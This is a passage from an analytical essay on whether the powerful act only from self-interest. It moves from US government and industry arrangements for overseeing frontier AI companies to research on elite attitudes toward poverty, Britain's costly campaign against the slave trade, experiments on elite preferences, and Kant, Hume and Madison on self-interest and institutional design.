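The government had shown that it could stop a company without waiting for its rivals. According to Fortune, in the two months before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model of its own after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These interruptions lasted about as long as Anthropic's later voluntary delay. But the government had published few rules, so a company could not easily tell how to avoid another interruption.

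The government tried a gentler approach on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The accord is not a law, and Basu (2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

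The accord brought in companies that had not matched Anthropic's offer, including Meta, and Zuckerberg praised it. But its terms were less demanding than what Anthropic had promised, and it did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also created no common auditor and no standard way of testing. Each company can hire its own auditor. Credit ratings had a similar weakness before 2008, when banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating.

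On 3 December officials met the companies and announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise, which was harder when each company acted alone. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

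None of this covers developers in China. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and he left agreement with them to the third step of his plan. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other's developers were moving.

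## Whether the powerful see what they depend on

Companies that know too little about their rivals may fail to protect an industry they all depend on. Powerful people may also know too little about the poor to notice how much their own lives depend on them, and if they don't notice, that dependence will not change how they behave. The sociologist Abram de Swaan took up this problem in *In Care of the State* (1988), a history of health care, schooling and welfare in Europe and the United States. He argued that European elites began to act against poverty when they realised it was hurting them too.

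### What an elite has to believe

De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000), in *Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, say that members of an elite have social consciousness to the extent that they believe three things:

- *Interdependence.* Poverty affects them, either as a threat (disease, crime, revolt) or as an opportunity, since poor people could become workers, soldiers, customers or voters.
- *Responsibility.* They bear some responsibility for the condition of the poor.
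- *Efficacy.* A workable way to help exists, or someone could create one.

An elite can hold any two of these beliefs without the third. For example, clean water was worth up to £250,000 to the port merchants, but they would put no value on it if they thought epidemics came from the soil. If they understood the disease but expected four out of five public works to fail through corruption, they would value the project at £50,000 at most.

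De Swaan's theory is supposed to explain reform by self-interest, so it is odd that it also includes a sense of responsibility. If clean water costs £100,000 and saves the merchants £250,000, self-interest should be enough to make them pay for it. But they face a collective action problem. Suppose there are 100 merchants, and each £1,000 given buys a hundredth of the benefit. A merchant who gives £1,000 produces £2,500 of protection but gets only £25 of it himself. He will pay only if he feels he ought to or if a law makes everyone pay.

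De Swaan and colleagues therefore add a fourth obstacle, which is that the suspicion that other members of the elite will not contribute may stop anyone from starting. They think groups usually overcome it through small successes, after which people begin to praise those who give and shame those who don't. A group may even get started because its members wrongly believe that many others will join. According to Reis (2010), in *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites*, the rich in England at first organised poor relief themselves in their parishes, and the state took over because it could make free riders pay.

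### The missing fears

De Swaan based his theory on countries that are now rich. Reis and Moore's *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2008) collects studies of national elites in Brazil, South Africa, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Haiti. Fear of crime, epidemics, military weakness and revolt had helped persuade European elites to act in the nineteenth century, but these fears were not prominent among the five modern elites.

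Bangladesh is the clearest case. Hossain and colleagues report on interviews with about 100 members of its elite in 1997–98. They knew how widespread poverty was, and 72 per cent estimated that more than half the population was poor. But only 26 per cent linked poor migrants to crime, and they mostly meant petty crime. The interviewees blamed serious crime on gangs from middling backgrounds with friends in politics and the police. Hossain and Moore (1999) point out in *Elite Perceptions of Poverty* that this lack of fear had an advantage for the poor, because frightened elites sometimes turn to repression.

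Some of the old fears had gone out of date. When Britain recruited for the Boer War, it rejected 8,000 of 11,000 volunteers as unfit, and the shock helped bring about free school meals. A modern army needs fewer recruits, so its generals have less reason to worry about poor children's nutrition.

The lack of concern about disease is harder to defend. Cholera returned to Latin America in the 1990s and killed more than 3,300 people in Peru, and doctors were finding tuberculosis harder to control. Yet members of the Bangladeshi elite said that smoking caused tuberculosis, and their South African counterparts were surprised to be asked whether they could catch diseases from the poor. When cholera reached northeastern Brazil in 1993, rich families noticed the danger and chlorinated their private wells, kept their children away from poorer playmates, and dismissed maids and cooks who lived in infected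 neighbourhoods. People who see that poverty endangers them may avoid the poor instead of helping them.

Kalati and Manor (1999), in *Elite Perceptions of Poverty*, found that in South Africa the great distance between rich and poor, even within the same ethnic group, discouraged the rich from helping. The leaders of the African National Congress, which had come to power in 1994, were an exception. They wanted to tackle poverty and believed that all social groups depended on one another, but they put most of their effort into economic growth, which had achieved little by 1999.

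### Brazil's missing responsibility

Brazil is one of the most unequal countries in the world, and its elite knows this. In the 1990s Reis surveyed more than 300 Brazilian politicians, senior officials, business leaders and union leaders, and she later interviewed 80 members of the elite at length. When asked for the worst consequence of poverty in large cities, 52 per cent of those surveyed named violence, crime or insecurity, while only 8 per cent named social conflict or chaos.

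They also believed in remedies. Among them, 86 per cent considered free basic education both desirable and workable, and 80 per cent thought the same of public housing programmes. When Reis asked why social policies had failed, fewer than 5 per cent blamed a lack of money, while far more blamed bad planning or a lack of political will.

They did not feel that they themselves should do anything about it. They said that the government lacked the will to act, and even politicians and senior officials talked about the government as if they had no part in it. In the interviews, they wanted the state to pay for better schools but refused to pay higher taxes. Nearly all had helped a poor person they knew, but they felt no duty to help poor citizens in general. Elites in the Philippines made a similar distinction, but they regarded helping their own dependents as a social obligation and gained prestige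 from it.

Land reform was the most popular way to reduce inequality in the survey, but Reis learned in the interviews that many supporters hoped it would send the poor back to the countryside. That would address the elite's problem with crime, whether or not it helped the people who moved. The survey result is therefore weaker evidence that the elite felt responsibility than it first seems.

It is hard to tell whether a sense of responsibility would have led these people to act, or whether they denied responsibility because they did not want to pay. Brazil already collected a lot of tax for a country at its level of income, so their complaint about taxes had some basis. But much of the money came from taxes on goods, which take a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

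### Distrust of the poor

López, Moraes Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Economic and cultural determinants of elite attitudes toward redistribution*, looked for another reason why Brazilian elites did not act on a danger they recognised. They analysed 56 interviews with politicians, civil servants and business leaders. Reis and her colleagues had carried out 42 of these in 1998–99, and López and colleagues added the other 14 between 2011 and 2013. In 49 of the interviews, people described some way inequality harmed them. One businessman, who also had an apartment in New York, said he walked in the streets there but used a treadmill in São Paulo.

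Nearly all the elites interviewed thought redistribution was necessary, and they often described the poor as honest and hard-working. But in 39 of the interviews they also called the poor ignorant or irrational, without being asked. They feared that politicians would use social programmes to buy poor people's votes. They distrusted other members of the elite because they thought the poor were so easy to manipulate, which is a different form of De Swaan's fourth obstacle.

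López and colleagues then tested the idea by surveying 544 people in Brazil, South Africa and Uruguay between 2013 and 2015. They chose national politicians, top civil servants and heads of large companies at random, and replaced those who refused with others chosen the same way. Depending on the country, between 32 and 54 per cent of those they approached agreed to take part. They conducted nearly all the interviews in person.

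Each person judged whether each of ten policies, such as free health care, unemployment insurance and a basic income, was desirable and whether it was workable. López and colleagues multiplied the number of policies a person found desirable by the number they found workable, then divided by 100 to get a score between 0 and 1. Someone who found eight policies desirable and six workable would score 0.48.

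To measure attitudes to the poor, they asked whether most voters vote wisely or are uninformed and irrational. They also recorded whether respondents named a consequence of poverty that could threaten their own safety, and whether respondents thought people like themselves were responsible for solving inequality.

| | Brazil | South Africa | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called most voters uninformed and irrational | 77% | 59% | 33% |
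| Named a danger to their own safety | 68% | 84% | 64% |
| Held people like themselves responsible | 11% | 28% | 10% |
| Average support for redistribution (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Difference in support among those who called voters irrational | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The same difference after all adjustments | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Difference among those who named a danger, after all adjustments | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

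The adjustments covered the type of elite, age, sex, race, parents' education, willingness to pay more tax, whether the person valued liberty above equality, and the answers about danger and responsibility. After these adjustments, people in Brazil and South Africa who called voters irrational still supported redistribution noticeably less. In Uruguay the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. About 70 per cent of business leaders there called voters irrational, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of politicians and civil servants, so the effect of the opinion was hard to separate from the effect of being in business.

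Seeing a danger to oneself and accepting responsibility each made almost no difference in any of the three countries. This counts against de Swaan's theory, although the test was rough, since it grouped people who worried slightly about crime with people who never left home without a bodyguard. López and colleagues conclude that contempt for the poor cancels out any effect the danger might have had. But their main analysis estimates the two effects separately, so it doesn't show whether people who trusted voters would have responded more to the danger.

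The question about voters is also an imperfect measure of attitudes to the poor. Most voters in these countries had low incomes, and the Brazilian interviewees used "voters" and "the poor" interchangeably. But left-leaning parties governed all three countries at the time, so a business leader might have called voters irrational because he disliked the government they had elected. He would probably also have opposed redistribution, whatever he thought of the poor.

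Brazil's history suggests that contempt is only part of the explanation. In the early 2000s, business leaders initially accepted a left-wing government's programme of cash payments to poor families and higher minimum wages, and inequality fell. They withdrew their support when a recession made redistribution more expensive. The share of interviewees who called the poor ignorant or irrational was 64 per cent in the first round of interviews and 86 per cent in the much smaller second round, so a better opinion of the poor is unlikely to explain why business leaders had accepted the programme. The cost of redistribution is a simpler explanation for both their support and its withdrawal.

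### Whether power itself makes people blind

Psychologists have suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's position. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked some participants to remember having power over another person, and others to remember someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who had remembered having power, 33 per cent drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the rest.

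The experiment had only 57 participants. Charles Ebersole and many other psychologists repeated it with far more people in a 2016 project called Many Labs 3 and did not find the effect. In 2015, Judith Hall and two colleagues combined the results of about a hundred studies and found that people with more power or status were, if anything, slightly better at reading others.

These results make it doubtful that power directly damages people's ability to understand others. They are weaker evidence about rulers, because a student remembering a day in charge is very different from a minister who has lived apart from ordinary people for twenty years. The elites in Bangladesh and South Africa were ignorant of how poor people lived simply because they seldom dealt with them except as servants and did not have to find out.

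### Whether elite ideas can change

Hossain and colleagues see hope in this ignorance. Because members of an elite know little about the poor, they have few fixed ideas about them, and a skilful campaigner can change how they see poverty, as Charles Booth did in Victorian London. The researchers also say that elites who holiday abroad and send their children to American schools are easy to embarrass by accusing them of neglecting their own people.

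They also warn that the way experts describe poverty can make it look hopeless. In the late 1990s, international agencies counted 57 per cent of Bangladeshis as poor because they lived on less than a dollar a day. A minister who hears that number may decide that nothing can be done, but might feel differently about old people with no surviving children, deserted mothers, or families who cannot afford school uniforms, because each group is small enough to help. Elites in the countries they studied already believed in education, so a campaigner could begin with schools and then argue that pupils need meals and health care to learn.

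This strategy is sensible, but the evidence that it works comes mainly from Booth, and the London dock strike helped him. In Brazil, the low opinion of poor people's judgment was still common more than a decade later. Attitudes can also change for the worse. De Swaan and colleagues note that the belief that the poor are to blame for their poverty had largely disappeared from European debate but returned in the 1980s.

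### Testing the claim without circularity

If an elite's perceptions can change while its real situation stays the same, a claim about how it perceives its interests needs evidence of those perceptions. If the only evidence is the elite's conduct, nothing the elite does could disprove the claim.

The interviews and surveys avoid this problem because the researchers asked people what they believed instead of inferring it from what they did. López and colleagues found that people who saw a danger to themselves hardly differed in their support for redistribution from people who did not, which shows that the claim can fail such a test. But their survey compares opinions only with other opinions, so it does not show whether anyone who supported a policy later voted for it or paid for it.

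Stated beliefs can also be excuses. López and colleagues consider whether their interviewees insulted the poor to justify a selfish preference. They doubt it, because a Brazilian elite could have passed much of the cost of redistribution on to the middle class. This is only a partial answer, since many of the interviewees might have lost influence as well as money. People can also sincerely believe what suits them, as Hamburg's merchants may have done about cholera.

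Even candid interview answers need interpretation. In their *Introduction*, Reis and Moore ask how anyone can be sure that face-to-face interviews reveal what people really think. Two accounts of South Africa's elite differ, though both draw on Kalati and Manor's research. Hossain and colleagues wrote that most of the elite saw no direct harm to themselves from poverty, and blamed crime on organised gangs and the breakdown of law and order. Reis wrote that the same elite had no doubt that poverty harmed them and saw the poor as a dangerous class.

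Spending is harder to fake than stated concern. A businessman who buys an armoured car must believe that crime threatens him. But the purchase doesn't show that he thinks better schools would reduce crime, and without that belief, protecting himself is no reason to pay for them. It may even show that he has found a cheaper way to protect himself than funding schools.

The best test is to change what powerful people believe and then watch what they do, so that nobody has to guess their beliefs from their conduct. Jonas Hjort and his colleagues did this with Brazilian mayors in a study published in 2021. They invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Towns whose mayors attended were about 10 percentage points more likely to start sending the letters. But the letters cost little and brought in money for the mayors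 to spend. In a fair test of the claim about the powerful, researchers would teach them that they depend on people they could safely neglect, and then see whether they were willing to give something up.

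## Good conduct against interest, and bad conduct in spite of it

According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), Britain voluntarily gave up nearly 2 per cent of its national income every year between 1808 and 1867 to end the Atlantic slave trade. The Africans on slave ships could do almost nothing to help or harm British voters. If Britain did make this sacrifice, the powerful sometimes treat others well even when they don't see their own interests as tied to the whole.

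British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and slaves in British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Yet Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in the West Indian colonies. Britain also stationed warships off West Africa, and its diplomats bribed and threatened other governments to make them end the trade. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large importer, followed in 1867.

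### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimated the cost by adding up eight kinds of loss, each as a yearly average over the sixty years.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
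| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

They give the total as 1.78 per cent, but the rows add up to 1.95. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which they may have left out by mistake or because it overlaps with the supplies for slave traders.

Whichever total is right, the government itself spent only 0.14 per cent on the campaign and compensation, less than the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Nearly all the rest of the total is lost business and higher sugar prices. Those losses were real, but a merchant who stopped supplying slave ships could supply other ships, so the total is too high unless it allows for this. About 5,000 British people also died, most of them sailors who caught diseases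 off West Africa, and searching foreign ships led to serious quarrels with France and the United States.

The British knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade because it was inhuman, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million in compensation to slave owners was about 5 per cent of a year's national output, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and Parliament expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years to pay for it.

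### Whether abolition suited British capital

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition served British economic interests. He thought that the sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution, and that Britain's new industrialists wanted the cheapest sugar and had no reason to protect the planters. The humanitarians were sincere, but in his view they won because slavery no longer profited the people with political power.

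Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were thriving when Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's account of decline as discredited. Some historians, including David Ryden, still think that a glut of sugar hurt the planters just before abolition and made it easier for Parliament to act.

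Williams is more convincing about later events. The planters could count on 35 to 56 members of the House of Commons in the mid-1820s but fewer than 20 in 1833, so they were already weak when emancipation came. In 1846 Parliament removed the duties that had protected British colonial sugar, now grown by free workers. Those duties had cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Once they were gone, Britain bought more slave-grown sugar, and slave traders shipped more Africans to Brazil and Cuba.

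British planters certainly wanted to deprive their competitors of slaves after Britain freed its own, but they had little influence by the late 1830s, and almost everyone else in Britain would have gained from cheap Brazilian sugar. Interest better explains Denmark's decision in 1792 to end its slave trade. The Danish trade was small and required expensive forts in Africa, and the government expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

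### Who was willing to pay

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. A historian of abolition describes this gap in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* and says people can hold a principle for a long time without feeling compelled to act on it.

Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign against slavery mainly to Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who worshipped outside the Church of England. Dissenters had to pay tithes to the established Church, and the law barred them from the universities and many public offices. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed their missionaries. Dissenters came to see the slave owners, the aristocracy and the Church as a single corrupt establishment, and fighting slavery was one way to fight that establishment at home.

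Most party leaders cared much less about slavery, but they had reasons to go along with abolition. In 1807, conceding it let conservatives who refused to extend the vote show that they listened to the public, and its effects would fall mostly overseas. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, while the two main parties were never more than 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Offending Dissenters could therefore lose either party an election. When the Whig government proposed in 1841 to let in foreign sugar on equal terms, 33 of its own MPs deserted it, and it fell.

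Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied how MPs voted on proposals to end the naval patrols, which at their peak took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet. According to Marginal Revolution, they found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported the patrols. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kaufmann and Pape's explanation, since an MP may have voted for the patrols out of principle or out of fear of voters who had principles.

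The planters had the most direct power over the slaves, and they gave it up only after Parliament overruled them and paid them £20 million. The slaves received no money, and most had to go on working for their former owners until 1838. Most party leaders had votes to gain from abolition. The real exceptions to the claim are the abolitionist voters, who knowingly accepted higher taxes and prices to help people who could not repay them.

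Many abolitionists, however, believed that God would punish England for slavery, and in 1807 one of their leaders, James Stephen, blamed it for the country's wars. A voter who wanted abolition for this reason was acting from an interest in his country's safety, even if abolition had no effect on it. But this fear explains why he wanted Britain to stop trading in slaves much better than it explains why he would pay for ships to stop Brazilians from doing so. The cutlers of Sheffield gave the slave trade's inhumanity as their reason.

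Britain's campaign is therefore fairly strong evidence against "only". It is stronger evidence than American restraint with the atomic bomb, which may also have served American interests. But Kaufmann and Pape found no other clear case on this scale, and the voters' compassion did not extend to everyone Britain could harm. In 1839, while its patrols were chasing slave ships, Britain went to war with China over the opium trade.

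### Smith on the love of domination

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that slaves cost more than free workers, because a person who can never own anything has no reason to do more than he must. He thought masters kept slaves anyway because people love to domineer and hate having to persuade their inferiors. In his view, they did so wherever the crop was profitable enough to cover the extra expense, as sugar and tobacco were. Smith also doubted that owners would give up much out of kindness. When the Quakers of Pennsylvania freed their slaves, he inferred that they could not have owned very many.

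If Smith was right about the masters, the "when" half of the claim is doubtful. A ruler who hasn't noticed that fair treatment would benefit him can learn that it would, but one who enjoys mistreating people may know what he loses by it and think the enjoyment worth the loss.

The economist George Stigler paraphrased Adam Smith as saying that slavery panders to the pride of slaveholders and therefore serves their self-interest. Holmes (1990), in *The Secret History of Self-Interest*, objects that Smith contrasted interest with pride throughout *The Wealth of Nations*. Stigler's version makes interest mean whatever a person wants, and Macaulay had already shown that if interest means that, saying people act in their own interest tells us nothing. On Holmes's reading, Smith thought that most people are prudent most of the time, but that other motives can be strong enough to change history,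 as when Europe's great landowners ruined themselves through vanity.

Slavery was a poor example of Smith's point, at least in the American South. In 1958 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated that slaves were profitable for the average owner there, and later research confirmed this. According to Econlib, the average return was 8 to 10 per cent a year, comparable to that on other capital at the time. The planter took the crop while the slaves suffered, so his gain *G* was large and he bore almost none of the loss *L*. Many masters probably enjoyed their power too, but profit is enough to explain why they kept slaves.

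Smith's remarks about the American colonies hold up better. He thought that Britain would gain by letting them go but was unlikely to do so, because the sacrifice would be "mortifying to the pride" of any nation. Britain fought until 1783 to keep them and nearly doubled its national debt. Its trade with the independent United States soon exceeded its earlier trade with the colonies. In a private letter of 1779, King George III dismissed adding up the costs of the war as the reasoning of "a tradesman behind his counter". But he also predicted in the letter that the West Indies and Ireland would follow America out of the empire, so he may have been acting from pride or may have misjudged what Britain stood to lose.

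### Measuring what elites value

Experiments can separate motives more clearly than the king's letters can, though only for small sums. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and three co-authors had people divide money between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much the stranger got for each dollar they gave up.

Suppose someone has $12 to split with another person. If each dollar he gives turns into two, he can make the shares equal by giving $4, which leaves both with $8. If each dollar shrinks to 50 cents, he must give $8, which leaves both with $4. So a person who cares mostly about equality will give more when giving is wasteful, while one who cares mostly about efficiency will give more when a dollar goes further. Fisman and one of his co-authors, Daniel Markovits, explained the idea in Slate (2015) with the image of a leaky bucket. People differ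 in how large a leak they will accept when moving money from the rich to the poor.

The elite in the experiment were 208 Yale Law School students who took part between 2007 and 2013, according to Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality*. They favoured efficiency over equality by four to one, Boston University reports, while a sample of the American public split about evenly. The students were also less fair-minded than the public, according to the abstract, which Bownds (2015) reproduces in *The wealthy are different from you and me*. Students who cared more about equality were more likely to later work for a nonprofit, so their choices in the game had some connection with their careers.

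These results are uncertain. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* that another team failed to replicate them. They also point out that a student dividing his own money may keep it out of selfishness, regardless of what he thinks is fair.

They avoided that problem by having 271 business students at Cornell divide other people's money. The researchers paired online workers, and in each pair the winner started with $6 and the loser with nothing. The students could move money between the two at no cost to themselves. When a coin toss had picked the winner, the inequality the students chose was equivalent, on average, to $4.30 for the winner and $1.70 for the loser. Samples of ordinary Americans in earlier studies had chosen the equivalent of about $3.90 and $2.10. The two groups differed less when the winner had done more work. But when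 each dollar taken from a lucky winner gave the loser only 50 cents, the students accepted far more inequality than when nothing was lost, whereas ordinary Americans barely respond to such waste.

Self-interest cannot explain the students' choices, since they had nothing to lose by being generous. Compared with the public, they seem to care more about avoiding waste and less about reducing inequality. A ruler with these values might readily build a sewer, which is worth more than it costs, but hesitate to support people with disabilities who will never produce anything he can measure. However, the students were not yet rulers, and most of the money went to strangers they would never meet.

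In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed nearly 700 founders and chief executives of technology companies, most of them millionaires, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In the American sample, 83 per cent supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82 per cent supported health care for everyone even if it meant higher taxes. But 82 per cent also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic Party donors.

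These entrepreneurs were willing to share their money but not control of their companies. Hamburg's merchants and the American business leaders who helped design Social Security had taken much the same position. Weak unions are in a founder's interest, but Broockman and colleagues think values also help explain the entrepreneurs' views. Computer science students at Stanford, who mostly had no companies to protect, already held many of the same views, while biology students did not.

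People can support a tax in a survey without having to pay it, and only 16 per cent of those Broockman and colleagues approached took part. Opinions may also have changed since Elon Musk and several other prominent technology investors backed Donald Trump in 2024.

### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. The shopkeeper is honest because a good reputation brings in customers. Kant thought this conduct was right but had no moral worth, because the man did not act from duty.

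The child gets a fair price whether the shopkeeper is honest out of self-interest or principle. For people who depend on the powerful, it matters more whether the honesty will last. Suppose the shopkeeper could make an extra £1 by cheating the child, but would lose £20 of future business if the parents found out. It is in his interest to be honest if the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. If he moves his shop to a harbour where passengers stop for an hour and never return, he has no future business to lose, and it is in his interest to cheat them all. A shopkeeper who thought cheating was wrong might treat the passengers as fairly as his old neighbours.

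Values can fail too. Kant also describes a man who enjoys helping others until his own troubles leave him with no sympathy for them. Kant holds that if the man keeps helping from duty alone, his conduct has moral worth for the first time, but many people in his position would stop. Whether values or interests give better protection depends on which is more likely to change. British voters opposed the slave trade for longer than many alliances based on interest have lasted, but they were not willing to pay more for sugar indefinitely.

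### Designing for knaves

Hume thought that constitutions should rely on interest. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he recommends treating every man as a knave who pursues only his private interest. He admits that most people are better than this, and finds it strange that a maxim can be "true in politics" but false in fact. He attributes this to people behaving worse in groups. A man who does something shameful for his party can count on its approval, so his sense of honour no longer restrains him.

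James Madison built on a similar idea in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, they would need no government. Since they are not, each branch of government should have both the power and a personal motive to resist the others. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to identify good rulers in advance. A system that restrains knaves also restrains people who only pretended to be honest, and it does little harm to honest people.

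Peter Turchin, a scientist who studies how large societies cooperate, thinks laws and institutions cannot work if everyone is purely self-interested. He made this argument in a public letter to the economist Branko Milanovic. By Turchin's account, Milanovic believed that businesspeople should pursue their own gain and leave morality to laws and institutions. Turchin replied that if everyone did this, criminals would pay the police to look away and judges would sell their verdicts. Institutions make it easier for decent people to punish cheats, but they depend on some people wanting to do so.

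A hypothetical factory could save $1 million by dumping waste. Five officials, from the local inspector to the judge, could each stop it. If each would look away for $50,000, the factory can bribe them all for $250,000 and dump the waste. Appointing a sixth official to watch the other five only raises the total to $300,000. But if each official has a one-in-five chance of being someone who refuses all bribes and reports them, the chance that all five are corrupt is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the scheme fails about two times in three.

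This supports Turchin's main point but also suggests he overstates how much virtue a society needs. In a reply to a reader, he says good institutions are worthless unless a substantial majority has absorbed cooperative values. In the example, one honest official in five is enough to stop most schemes, because the institution lets any one official act. Thirty or so committed abolitionists in the House of Commons, with determined voters behind them, likewise got hundreds of less principled politicians to act against the slave trade.

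Turchin's main historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where powerful people enriched themselves and output collapsed. He says output fell by more than half, but most estimates are nearer 40 per cent. Russia had weak courts and regulators as well as greedy businessmen, so the example does not show that good institutions would have failed without good values. He also cites experiments in which economics students contributed less to public goods than other students. He blames their teachers, but selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. A reader of his letter objected that economists who study institutions have long known that the people who enforce rules must be policed too.

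Relying on interest can also weaken the values that had led people to behave well. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that several Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as a service they could buy, and it stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. A larger fine might have worked, but only for as long as the centres could enforce it.

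Madison did not think that good design could fully replace character. In *Federalist No. 55* he wrote that republican government depends on people's better qualities more than any other form of government does. He and Turchin differ mainly in emphasis, since both want honest people in positions where they can stop dishonest ones. This arrangement is weakest when a single ruler chooses all the officials, because he can pick five who take bribes. It then doesn't help that one in five of the people he passed over would have refused.
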